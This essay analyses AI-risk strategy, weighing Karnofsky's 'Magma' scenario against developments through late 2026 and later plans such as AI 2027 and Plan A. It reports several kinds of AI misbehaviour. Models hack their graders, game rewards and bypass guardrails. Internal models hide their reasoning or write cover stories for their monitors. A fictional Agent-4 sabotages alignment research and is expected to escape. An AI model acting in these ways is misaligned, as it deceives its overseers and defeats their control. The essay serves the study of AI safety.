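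Events have so far supported Karnofsky on the first point. By 2026, companies were letting AI agents use computers with little supervision, including the agents that attacked computer systems and tried to hack their grader in the incident Amodei described. People noticed that incident, which supports the reader's view. But unnoticed attacks wouldn't be on record, and Karnofsky's story also has many visible incidents before the end.

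### Two stories of success

Karnofsky also has two success stories, which he mentions in *Success without dignity*. One assumes a fairly gradual takeoff and the other a more sudden one. Both need a leading AI lab (Magma's role) and a standards-and-monitoring organisation (IAIA's role) to make many good choices. He later cited them as examples of how things could go well without any single pivotal act.

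In a gradual takeoff, the leading company can use each AI system it trusts to supervise a slightly stronger one. Safety standards also have time to spread. Karnofsky imagines a voluntary rule for any AI that seems able to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. A company with such an AI couldn't deploy it, or train much larger models, without strong evidence of security and alignment. In his scenario, several leading companies sign up, and companies that refuse find it harder to attract staff and customers. Governments later hire the people who ran the scheme, copy its rules and enforce them.

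He expects such a standard to be easy to evade at first but thinks it could still change behaviour. He also sees a serious risk that slowing the careful companies could let careless ones overtake them.

A sudden takeoff leaves little time for any of this, so more depends on the leading developer, which would have to resist running its new method at full power. Karnofsky thinks a lead of several months could then allow a huge amount of automated alignment research. If that research failed, the same systems might at least produce demonstrations of danger strong enough to persuade others to stop.

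The sudden version is more fragile because one company's bad decision could ruin it. In the gradual version, other companies and regulators have more chances to correct a mistake, but they have to keep making good decisions for longer.

### Success without dignity

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if people made few of those good choices. He assumes essentially no further growth in the size or influence of the field working on existential risk from misaligned AI, and no very surprising discoveries from it. He still gives humanity a "nontrivial" chance, meaning more than 10%, of avoiding an AI takeover. This figure isn't directly comparable to the estimates for Magma, because those assume a careful leader.

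His argument starts with AI of roughly human level. He thinks it plausible that aligning such AI will be easy, or even that there will be no problem to solve, but equally plausible that it will be "fiendishly hard". If alignment is easy and cheap, most developers will do it even if they don't worry much about takeover, and aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People could then use the aligned systems for research, monitoring and defence before much stronger AI arrives.

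Karnofsky gives several reasons why aligning these systems might be easy. A model trained on human writing may already understand what a supervisor wants. Deceiving the supervisor may be too hard for a merely human-level system if people run even basic checks. Companies might also invest heavily in finding dangerous behaviour because they fear lawsuits, whether or not they worry about AI takeover.

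Karnofsky thought the shortest path from the AI of March 2023 to transformative AI looked fairly favourable. At the time, the best models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, so they had few chances to learn that deception is rewarded. He guessed that this would get worse, and from 2024 developers did use much more reinforcement learning to train their models to reason and to carry out long tasks. This weakens one of his reasons for optimism but not the others.

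He also writes that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from up close, citing the eradication of smallpox as one example. He expects society to handle AI just as badly, with weak standards, imperfect security and reckless people even at the best companies. But these flawed measures may still work, just as a bednet with large holes may still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof is on people who say luck can't be enough to avoid a takeover, since a takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions leave a lot open. This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't show whether the chance of success is 10% or 60%.

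One commenter thought the starting point should be more pessimistic, and argued that the people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. Social media companies, for example, did little about the ways their products might harm society. The commenter therefore doubted that things would go well by default, and thought a good outcome would require an unusual improvement in how people control technology.

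Other commenters argued about whether it matters that AI learns human values easily. One was optimistic because human writing contains so much information about what people want. Another replied that knowing what people want is the easy part, and that the AI also has to care. This commenter pointed to autocrats, who usually understand their subjects' wishes but often treat them badly after years of unchecked power. An AI that was only as well aligned as a typical person might therefore be unsafe once it became much more powerful than everyone else.

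### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes humanity will almost certainly fail. In 2022 he wrote that people weren't going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity" by improving the odds even if they didn't expect to win. Karnofsky chose his title as a reply to that phrase.

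Yudkowsky expects warnings to achieve little. If researchers find a sign that a model is planning to deceive its operators, he expects that nobody will know how to build a model that won't do this, and that managers will continue because the sign is uncertain and rivals are close behind. Even if two leading companies backed off, he thinks another would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

He also thinks surprises are more likely to hurt than help. A rocket engineer who has misunderstood something fundamental should expect an explosion, not a perfect flight on half the fuel. He concludes that a plan that initially seems 40% likely to work has no real chance in a field as complicated and untested as alignment. By that rule, all four of Lifland's routes would fail. The rocket comparison is a good reason to lower an optimistic estimate, but it doesn't show that the correct estimate is almost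 zero.

Yudkowsky measures progress in the log odds of survival, where each doubling of the odds is one "bit". If Lifland is right, Magma's odds are 1 to 3, and one bit would raise its chance from 25% to 40%. If the chance were one in a million, one bit would raise it only to about two in a million. Karnofsky believes humanity is in the range where such improvements make a large difference.

Karnofsky and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, discussed one source of the disagreement at length. Soares thinks an AI can hardly reach even human-level ability without acquiring ambitious aims that its developers didn't intend. Karnofsky disagreed, but he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after much more thought. He doubted that most people should trust Soares or Yudkowsky enough to be certain that AI would be dangerous by default.

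### Where they disagree

Karnofsky gives three main arguments for expecting failure: AI may quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, human-level AI may have ambitious misaligned aims by default, and a few misaligned systems may be able to defeat many aligned ones. He considers all three plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right.

If each of the three had a 50% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 12.5%, which is close to Karnofsky's threshold of 10%. If they tended to be right or wrong together, that chance would be higher. Even if at least one were right, Magma could still fail in some other way.

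A jump in capability would force people to align AI they couldn't supervise, without first getting help from trustworthy human-level systems. Karnofsky thought such systems could do a lot of work even if they had only months. Yudkowsky's pessimism implies that a period of such useful and trustworthy help is unlikely.

The question about ambitious aims is whether an AI can be capable without them. An AI that carries out long projects has to get around obstacles, and it might come to treat human correction as another one. Karnofsky replies that current training methods aren't clearly set up to produce AI that pursues a goal by any means available, and that AI might instead learn many limited habits and ordinary human concepts. If Soares is right, Siegmann's 10 to 60% chance that AI is aligned by default is much too high. Lifland's estimate would also be weaker, since his routes rely on AI doing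 much of the research.

People also differ in how they combine the possible problems. Karnofsky notes that some people think a catastrophe would require many failures, while others think avoiding one requires many things to go right. Suppose Magma has five safety measures that each work 80% of the time, independently. If any one is enough, Magma fails 0.03% of the time. If it needs all five, it fails 67% of the time. Two people who agree about every safety measure could therefore reach very different estimates, and Karnofsky thinks neither picture is clearly right.

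### Christiano's warning in 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train AI, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

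This is close to what Cotra feared for Magma in 2022. Christiano's ideas influenced the original series, so his warning isn't independent support for its theory. But he gave it after seeing four more years of AI development, including models that try to cheat on their tests.

Christiano's statement is also a forecast, while the estimates for Magma are conditional on the nearcast. For a takeover to happen within three years, someone has to build powerful enough AI in that time, and its developers and everyone else then have to fail to control it. If "high" meant 20%, for example, and such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, the chance of takeover given its arrival would be 40%. Christiano gave no number, so we can't tell from his remark whether Lifland or Siegmann was closer. He does seem to think a situation like Magma's could be very near.

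## Do real leading developers match the imagined one?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest real counterparts to Magma in late 2026. Both have unreleased models much stronger than anything they sell, and Anthropic has told investors that AI may soon dramatically speed up its progress. But neither company has a clear lead over the other, and several developers that give their models away are only months behind.

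### How long is the lead?

Lifland and Siegmann doubted from the start that a real lead would fall between 6 and 24 months, because companies might cooperate, which would give the leader more time, or steal each other's secrets, which would give it less. Most of the 2026 measurements are closer to the short end.

The top company is barely ahead of the second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Parekh's newsletter scoreboard of the two companies, *AI* (2026), gave their models the same score. This doesn't by itself rule out the scenario, because Karnofsky allowed that Magma's slack might come from having rivals about as cautious as itself. In that case, the relevant lead is over the most advanced developer that is less cautious.

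Some of the most likely candidates publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on the market first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier flagships fell between the two, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

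Other groups use different measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a comparison of the length of task each kind of model can handle. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public data from those with private data. Two estimates cover only hacking. One is Barry's, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the other is a July figure repeated in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

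| What is compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, estimate of July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, for the model GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

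The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. If so, the lead is slightly longer than the public scores imply and just reaches Karnofsky's range. The trend is unclear. AISI saw the hacking gap shrink from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap has risen slightly from three months.

All these figures look backwards. Magma needs to know how long its rivals will take to reach the level it has now, and that depends on how fast each side is moving:

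time for a rival to catch up = past lag × (leader's speed / rival's speed)

By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, open models would reach the closed models' present level in about 3.1 months rather than 4.4. But if the leader were moving twice as fast as its rivals, rivals four months behind would need eight months to reach its present level. So the lag between past releases doesn't directly measure how much time Magma would have.

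Rivals can also speed up by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

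The answer would change Magma's decision. If the official is right, releasing a model shortens Magma's lead because rivals can copy its outputs. Holding the model back would then give Magma a longer lead than the lag between released models suggests. If distillation is a minor factor, rivals would catch up at about the same time whether or not Magma released the model.

If the real lead over less careful developers is three to eight months, Magma could still delay for some weeks or a few months to do testing and repairs, and the case for waiting while a rival is unlikely to deploy would still hold for that long. But Magma couldn't finish the slow work Karnofsky had in mind, such as developing a secure operating system, and it would need agreements with its peers much sooner. Anthropic's policy makes some stronger safety measures conditional on a clear lead or on other companies doing the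 same, and the first condition is hard to meet while OpenAI is this close.

### Leads that nobody outside can see

Public scores leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

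The two kinds of lead are related in a simple way:

lead in unreleased models = lead in released models + (leader's holding time − rival's holding time)

Holding time here is how long a company has a model before releasing it. Suppose a leader holds each model for six months and a rival holds each for one. A three-month lead in released models then means an eight-month lead in developing them. The scenario starts when Magma could deploy, so the eight-month lead is the relevant one.

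It probably helps Anthropic and OpenAI against developers who publish quickly, but not against each other. Each used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography before their joint announcement in December. In mathematics, an Anthropic researcher used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. This evidence is rough because the companies withheld the dates of the cryptographic discoveries, but it doesn't suggest that either is a year ahead.

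A private lead is also easy to lose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that if a company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe even the weights. This was half of the doubt Lifland and Siegmann raised in 2022. A company might hold back for six months, relying on a lead it had already lost.

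### Is transformative AI knowably near?

Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build something like PASTA within about a year. For Anthropic, the best outside evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusually deep access to the company. The report's main finding, as AP (2026) reported it, is that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago.

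Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling means more than it seems to. Cotra, who invented Magma, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from using more computing power and from using it more efficiently. If AI speeds up only the second, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
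2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. She guesses that the speed-up is now about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from using internal models. Cotra compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. The two figures are encouragingly close, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's estimate depends on rough assumptions at each step.

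Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI research done by AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the best previous sustained rate. The company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR's findings led Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project to shorten their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies choose to slow down substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted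 to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

If they are right, the scenario's assumption now describes the present rather well. But the assumption is that transformative AI is *knowably* near, and their forecasting record raises doubts about whether this can be known. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for a less demanding milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move by a year or more within months are a weak basis for a decision that depends on whether transformative AI is one year away or three.

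The November evidence also comes largely from one METR report. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and Cotra's argument starts from it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true increase in Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's leaders can see all of the evidence, so they may be able to tell whether transformative AI is near, while governments and rivals have to take their word for it. A warning from Magma would then persuade fewer people than Karnofsky hoped.

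In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the forecasters' picture of what comes next. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

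The point about organisations seems strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but it is weaker for Magma because a single company can reorganise its own research much faster than an economy can change. The point about open-ended tasks is harder to answer. An AI might improve on every measurable target and still be bad at deciding which research matters, and extrapolating from measured progress would then be misleading.

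If transformative AI is further off than Magma thinks, Magma loses money and influence by delaying for a long time, with little benefit, and governments may ignore its next warning. Better security and honest testing would still be worthwhile, as would the work on a monitoring agency, which takes more than a year anyway.

### Many small decisions

Karnofsky expected a real developer to face a series of modest decisions rather than the single large one Magma faces. This has happened. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 already topped Artificial Analysis's ranking.

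Small risks add up across such a series. If, for example, each of twenty releases carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A company that would never accept an 18% risk in a single decision could reach it without any one release looking reckless. Magma would therefore need a limit on the total risk as well as a test for each model.

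Developers also choose who gets a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months of the announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

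This is close to defensive deployment as Karnofsky imagined it, carried out with a lead of about five months. The advantage was real but short, and finding 10,000 vulnerabilities does not fix them. The finding about safeguards rests on Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting a competitor's free model as dangerous. However, Barry independently ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

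Companies also use models themselves before anyone else can, which is the biggest difference between the real situation and a simple choice between deploying and holding back. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Others in the debate ask whether to train new models at all.

Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it or copying its outputs, but does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself causes harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models, for example, were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

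Internal use can also defeat the purpose of a delay. In the nearcast, Magma waits to make its system safer. But if a company withholds a model from sale for six months while its researchers use it to build a stronger one, its most dangerous system at the end will be a new one. Rivals and governments may not even know that the new model exists. The deployment problem then becomes several questions: whether to train a model, whether to let it do AI research, which outsiders should have it, and when to release it to everyone. A company can be right to delay a general release but wrong to keep the model from doing AI research, for instance if it would help with safety research.

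### A different way of training

In the scenario, Magma trains its AI with human feedback on diverse tasks. Real developers still use human feedback, but they now rely much more on reinforcement learning that rewards the model for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Karnofsky had feared a shift towards more reinforcement learning.

At first, the change produced no very large jumps in ability, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He measured progress by the length of software task that a model could complete half the time. This length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress was faster but still gradual, which gives a developer more chances to learn from weaker models than a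 sudden jump would.

The effect on safety looks worse. Unlike Cotra's human judges, an automatic test can't be flattered, but a model may be able to pass it by tampering with it. Mills reports that as AI systems become more capable, they get better at gaming their rewards, and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating leads to a higher score. Cotra's argument can apply to automatic tests too, because it requires only a gap between what earns the reward and what the developer wants, and a model clever enough to find that gap.

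So the danger in the scenario remains even though this assumption fails, and the failure probably increases it. When a program gives most of the scores, Magma should work less on training better human judges and more on building tests that a model can't tamper with.

Reinforcement learning on results may also weaken one of the checks companies use. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of rule-breaking. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the systems, but one would expect this behaviour if training rewards the result and monitoring penalises the honest explanation.

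Magma's plan to use AI for alignment research has a further problem. Training AI by rewarding results works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program. It is hard for anyone to check whether an alignment method will still work on a stronger system. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that there is a wide gap between these two kinds of task, AI will speed up the research that makes models more powerful sooner than the research that makes them safe. Each month of Magma's lead would then produce less progress on safety than the nearcast assumed.

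### Are the leaders good actors?

Karnofsky assumed that Magma both intends to do what is good for humanity and actually does it. Some of what real developers have done fits this assumption. Anthropic gave METR access and let it disclose when the company had redacted something and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Sam Altman has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

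In other respects, real developers don't match the imagined one. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". In November, METR reported that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, at a valuation Parekh puts at about $1.2 trillion, so many more owners would now lose money from a delay.

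Unhappy employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so Mills's sources might not be typical. Company statements have the opposite bias. Actions are better evidence, but the most informative one is ambiguous. Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Karnofsky recommended this kind of selective sharing, but a company that wanted only to protect its commercial secrets would redact much the same things and give the same reason.

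An outsider can't tell whether a company matches the imagined developer by watching whether it follows the nearcast's advice, because much of that advice is also good business for whoever is ahead. Staying ahead, keeping methods secret and selling safe products widely all bring in money. Actions that put the company at a disadvantage and that others can verify are more informative, such as not using a finished model for internal research and letting evaluators confirm this.

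Some of the recommendations hold even if the assumption fails. Strong security and access for evaluators who can publish their findings protect the public whatever the company's motives. The recommendations that rely on Magma's private judgement become dangerous, especially the last resort of deploying a risky system because someone else's might be worse. Governments would have reason to take that decision away from the company, but without something like IAIA they have few ways to judge it themselves.

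## Do later plans for a leading developer reach the same answers?

Later plans mostly agree with Karnofsky that a careful developer should use its lead to make AI safe. But they assume a shorter lead, or none, and in several the developer keeps building until AI can do much of the safety research itself. Some also cover the case where the careful company isn't ahead, which the Magma scenario leaves out.

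The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer reused the name Magma in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published in January 2025. His Magma aims only to prevent catastrophes as large as a takeover by AI or by people who control AI. He calls the plan an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published that April, is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. After the company finds signs that its best model is working against it, the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and humans lose control; in the other, it slows down.

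In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted the options by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. In his Plan A, the major powers agree to slow down. Plan B has strong support from the US government but no such agreement. Plan C depends on a responsible company that happens to be in the lead, and Plan D depends on a few worried employees at a company that won't slow down.

Greenblatt, Lifland, Kokotajlo and three others later turned Plan A into a detailed scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote its accompanying alignment roadmap for the less favourable Plan C. Because these plans share so many authors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

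| Plan | Lead | What the developer does with the time | When it stops or slows | If it isn't ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast | 6–24 months | Safety work, security and deals | Before deploying a system it doesn't trust | Not covered |
| Clymer | None, but close to the front | Prepares for AI to do safety research | Some time after AI triples the speed of software research | May let others overtake it and put its resources into safety |
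| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months over China | Replaces a misaligned model | When it finds signs of misalignment | Gets computing power from other US companies |
| Roadmap for Plan C | 1–12 months | Makes AI trustworthy enough to take over the research | When AI is capable enough to take over the research | Not the main case |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Not needed | Shares safety research with everyone | Governments limit the pace | Follows the same rules |

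### How much time the developer has

Clymer's Magma is within a few months of the most advanced AI of early 2025. In *AI 2027*, other companies start 3–9 months behind OpenBrain, but its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind at the crucial choice. These gaps are closer than most of Karnofsky's range to the leads measured in late 2026.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks even a three-month lead over other American companies is too generous an estimate, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results. He makes this argument in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking for himself and not the institute. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the gaps between companies to widen as they used their best models to speed up their own research. So far Harms looks closer to the truth, since Anthropic and OpenAI were still almost level in late 2026.

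A short lead can still contain a lot of research if AI does most of the work:

research completed = length of the lead × speed-up from AI

In Clymer's example, AI makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, which would produce more than six years of progress. A six-month lead gives 18 months' worth of research at three times the normal speed and ten years' worth at 20 times, so a company that uses its lead too early gets much less research from it.

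The calculation assumes that AI speeds up safety research as well as the research that makes models more powerful. If people can't tell whether the AI's safety work is good, much of the extra output will be useless. Clymer expects companies to waste a lot of AI assistance for this reason unless they prepare to use it.

### When to stop building

Clymer wants Magma to develop more powerful AI at nearly full speed until AI makes software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Until then, he wants safety work to slow development by no more than about 5%. He says the threshold is fairly arbitrary and that the strategy "sure sounds reckless".

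He defends it by weighing its benefits against its downsides. He thinks that before the threshold, AI is probably too weak to pose much extreme risk, and rivals probably wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Better AI gives Magma more help with research, more convincing demonstrations of danger, and more money and influence. As AI improves, the downsides grow and some of the benefits shrink. For example, a still more powerful model may not make a demonstration much more persuasive, and it can't quickly produce more chips.

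Magma therefore spends most of its early safety budget on preparing for later systems. Clymer's top three priorities are telling the public about the danger, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security. The security work has to start early because chip makers need time to add new protections and government agencies need time to test a company's defences. He wants measures that other companies can adopt too, because thieves can steal AI from whichever company has the weakest security.

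Any company that considers itself responsible can use this advice to justify racing. The advice also applies only for a limited time, which may already be over. Clymer expected a tripling of the speed of software research to make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. If METR is roughly right that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled in a year, and AI caused most of the increase, Clymer's case for full speed no longer applies to Anthropic.

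After the threshold, Magma steers towards one of three end points:

- **AI replaces the human researchers.** Magma doesn't have to make superhuman AI safe by itself. It has to build an AI researcher that can finish the job at least as well as people could. This AI must be as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and as capable in everything that matters for safety, including wisdom.
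- **Developers agree on a long pause.** Clymer means a pause of more than about four months. This is the outcome he most prefers.
- **Magma lets others overtake it.** He calls this "self-destruction", though Magma would keep working on safety.

Karnofsky also wanted a trusted AI to help align its successors, but he mostly described it as an assistant and adviser to people. In Clymer's plan, people may eventually have almost no influence over the company. During a short "recovery phase" after the handover, staff might still discover that they had made a mistake and take back control. One reader doubted that the handover could be complete, because AI might learn to do the more objective parts of research long before it had good judgement about the rest.

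Greenblatt and Larsen give a more exact stopping point in their roadmap. By default, the leading company stops making its AI more capable once the AI could take over AI development and safety research from humans if it were trustworthy. The company then spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy, and deliberately hands this work over to it. The company keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AI will also need time to proceed safely.

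They would stop earlier if the company couldn't keep less capable systems under control, or if it had an unusually large lead. They would also slow down earlier if rivals were advancing mainly by stealing the company's models and methods. The company would then lose little of its lead by slowing down, because those rivals would slow down too.

Greenblatt and Larsen favor waiting because more capable AI gets more safety work done per month. But the company has to reach that level without losing control, and it may have to build more capable AI than it expects. If AI remains much worse at safety research than at making models more powerful, it will be extremely good at the latter by the time it can do both. Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely result of their plan, and that real companies will probably do something less sensible. They expect companies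 to build past the stopping point and gradually lose control of the research without ever deciding to hand it over.

### Slowing down with a two-month lead

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and runs its computer security by September 2027. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging alignment research. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but other staff reply that DeepCent is two months behind and that a slowdown would give up America's lead.

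A whistleblower leaks the warning to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. The story splits here, and in the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain's choice is harder than Magma's because OpenBrain already depends on the suspect model for its research and security, whereas Magma has to decide whether to deploy.

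In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and goes back to older models. It then builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot without people noticing. By January 2028, researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned.

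By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead. It stays competitive because the president has used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. By February, OpenBrain's newest model makes research 200 times faster, and DeepCent's makes it 150 times faster. American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

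The slowdown thus takes about three months, which is longer than OpenBrain's initial lead. Computing power from other companies makes up the difference, but Magma couldn't obtain that computing power without a government. Even with it, OpenBrain's researchers run short of time. When superintelligence arrives in April, AI systems have written most of the argument that it is safe, and some staff beg for more time to check.

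Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer this choice to racing but don't recommend the ending as a plan. They first wrote the racing ending, which they considered more plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They say the second ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and depends partly on luck. They also think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

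Harms considers the ending even less realistic than they do, and says it contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects Agent-4 to foresee that the committee might shut it down, and to escape first. He also doubts that national leaders would take misalignment so seriously, because people used to managing other people will tend to think they just need better oversight. He thinks that if either country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, enthusiasts would take models to other countries and continue there. He concludes that only a worldwide moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

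Whether Agent-4 would escape depends on guesses about the mind of a fictional system. The objection about being overtaken is stronger, because the story's own numbers support it. DeepCent caught up within about two months of the vote, and it would probably have taken the lead if the president hadn't intervened.

### If governments agree to slow down

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, removes the need for a lead. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

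In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes the deal as a ban on rapid, AI-driven bursts of AI research, combined with full openness about the data centres that train the most advanced models. Developers would publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Plan A reverses some of Karnofsky's advice. In his scenario, Magma keeps quiet about anything that would help careless developers catch up, because it can't stop them from using the information. Under Plan A, governments control the chips, so knowledge alone isn't enough to build a dangerous system, and everyone can learn from everyone else's safety work.

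The safety of this openness therefore depends on how well the governments control chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave at most 1.5% for a secret project. *AI 2027* includes a warning that if both countries switched their chips off, the side that was better at smuggling would gain an advantage over time. Plan A reduces that danger because the monitored data centres keep improving their AI. But a secret project could use the methods that everyone else had to publish.

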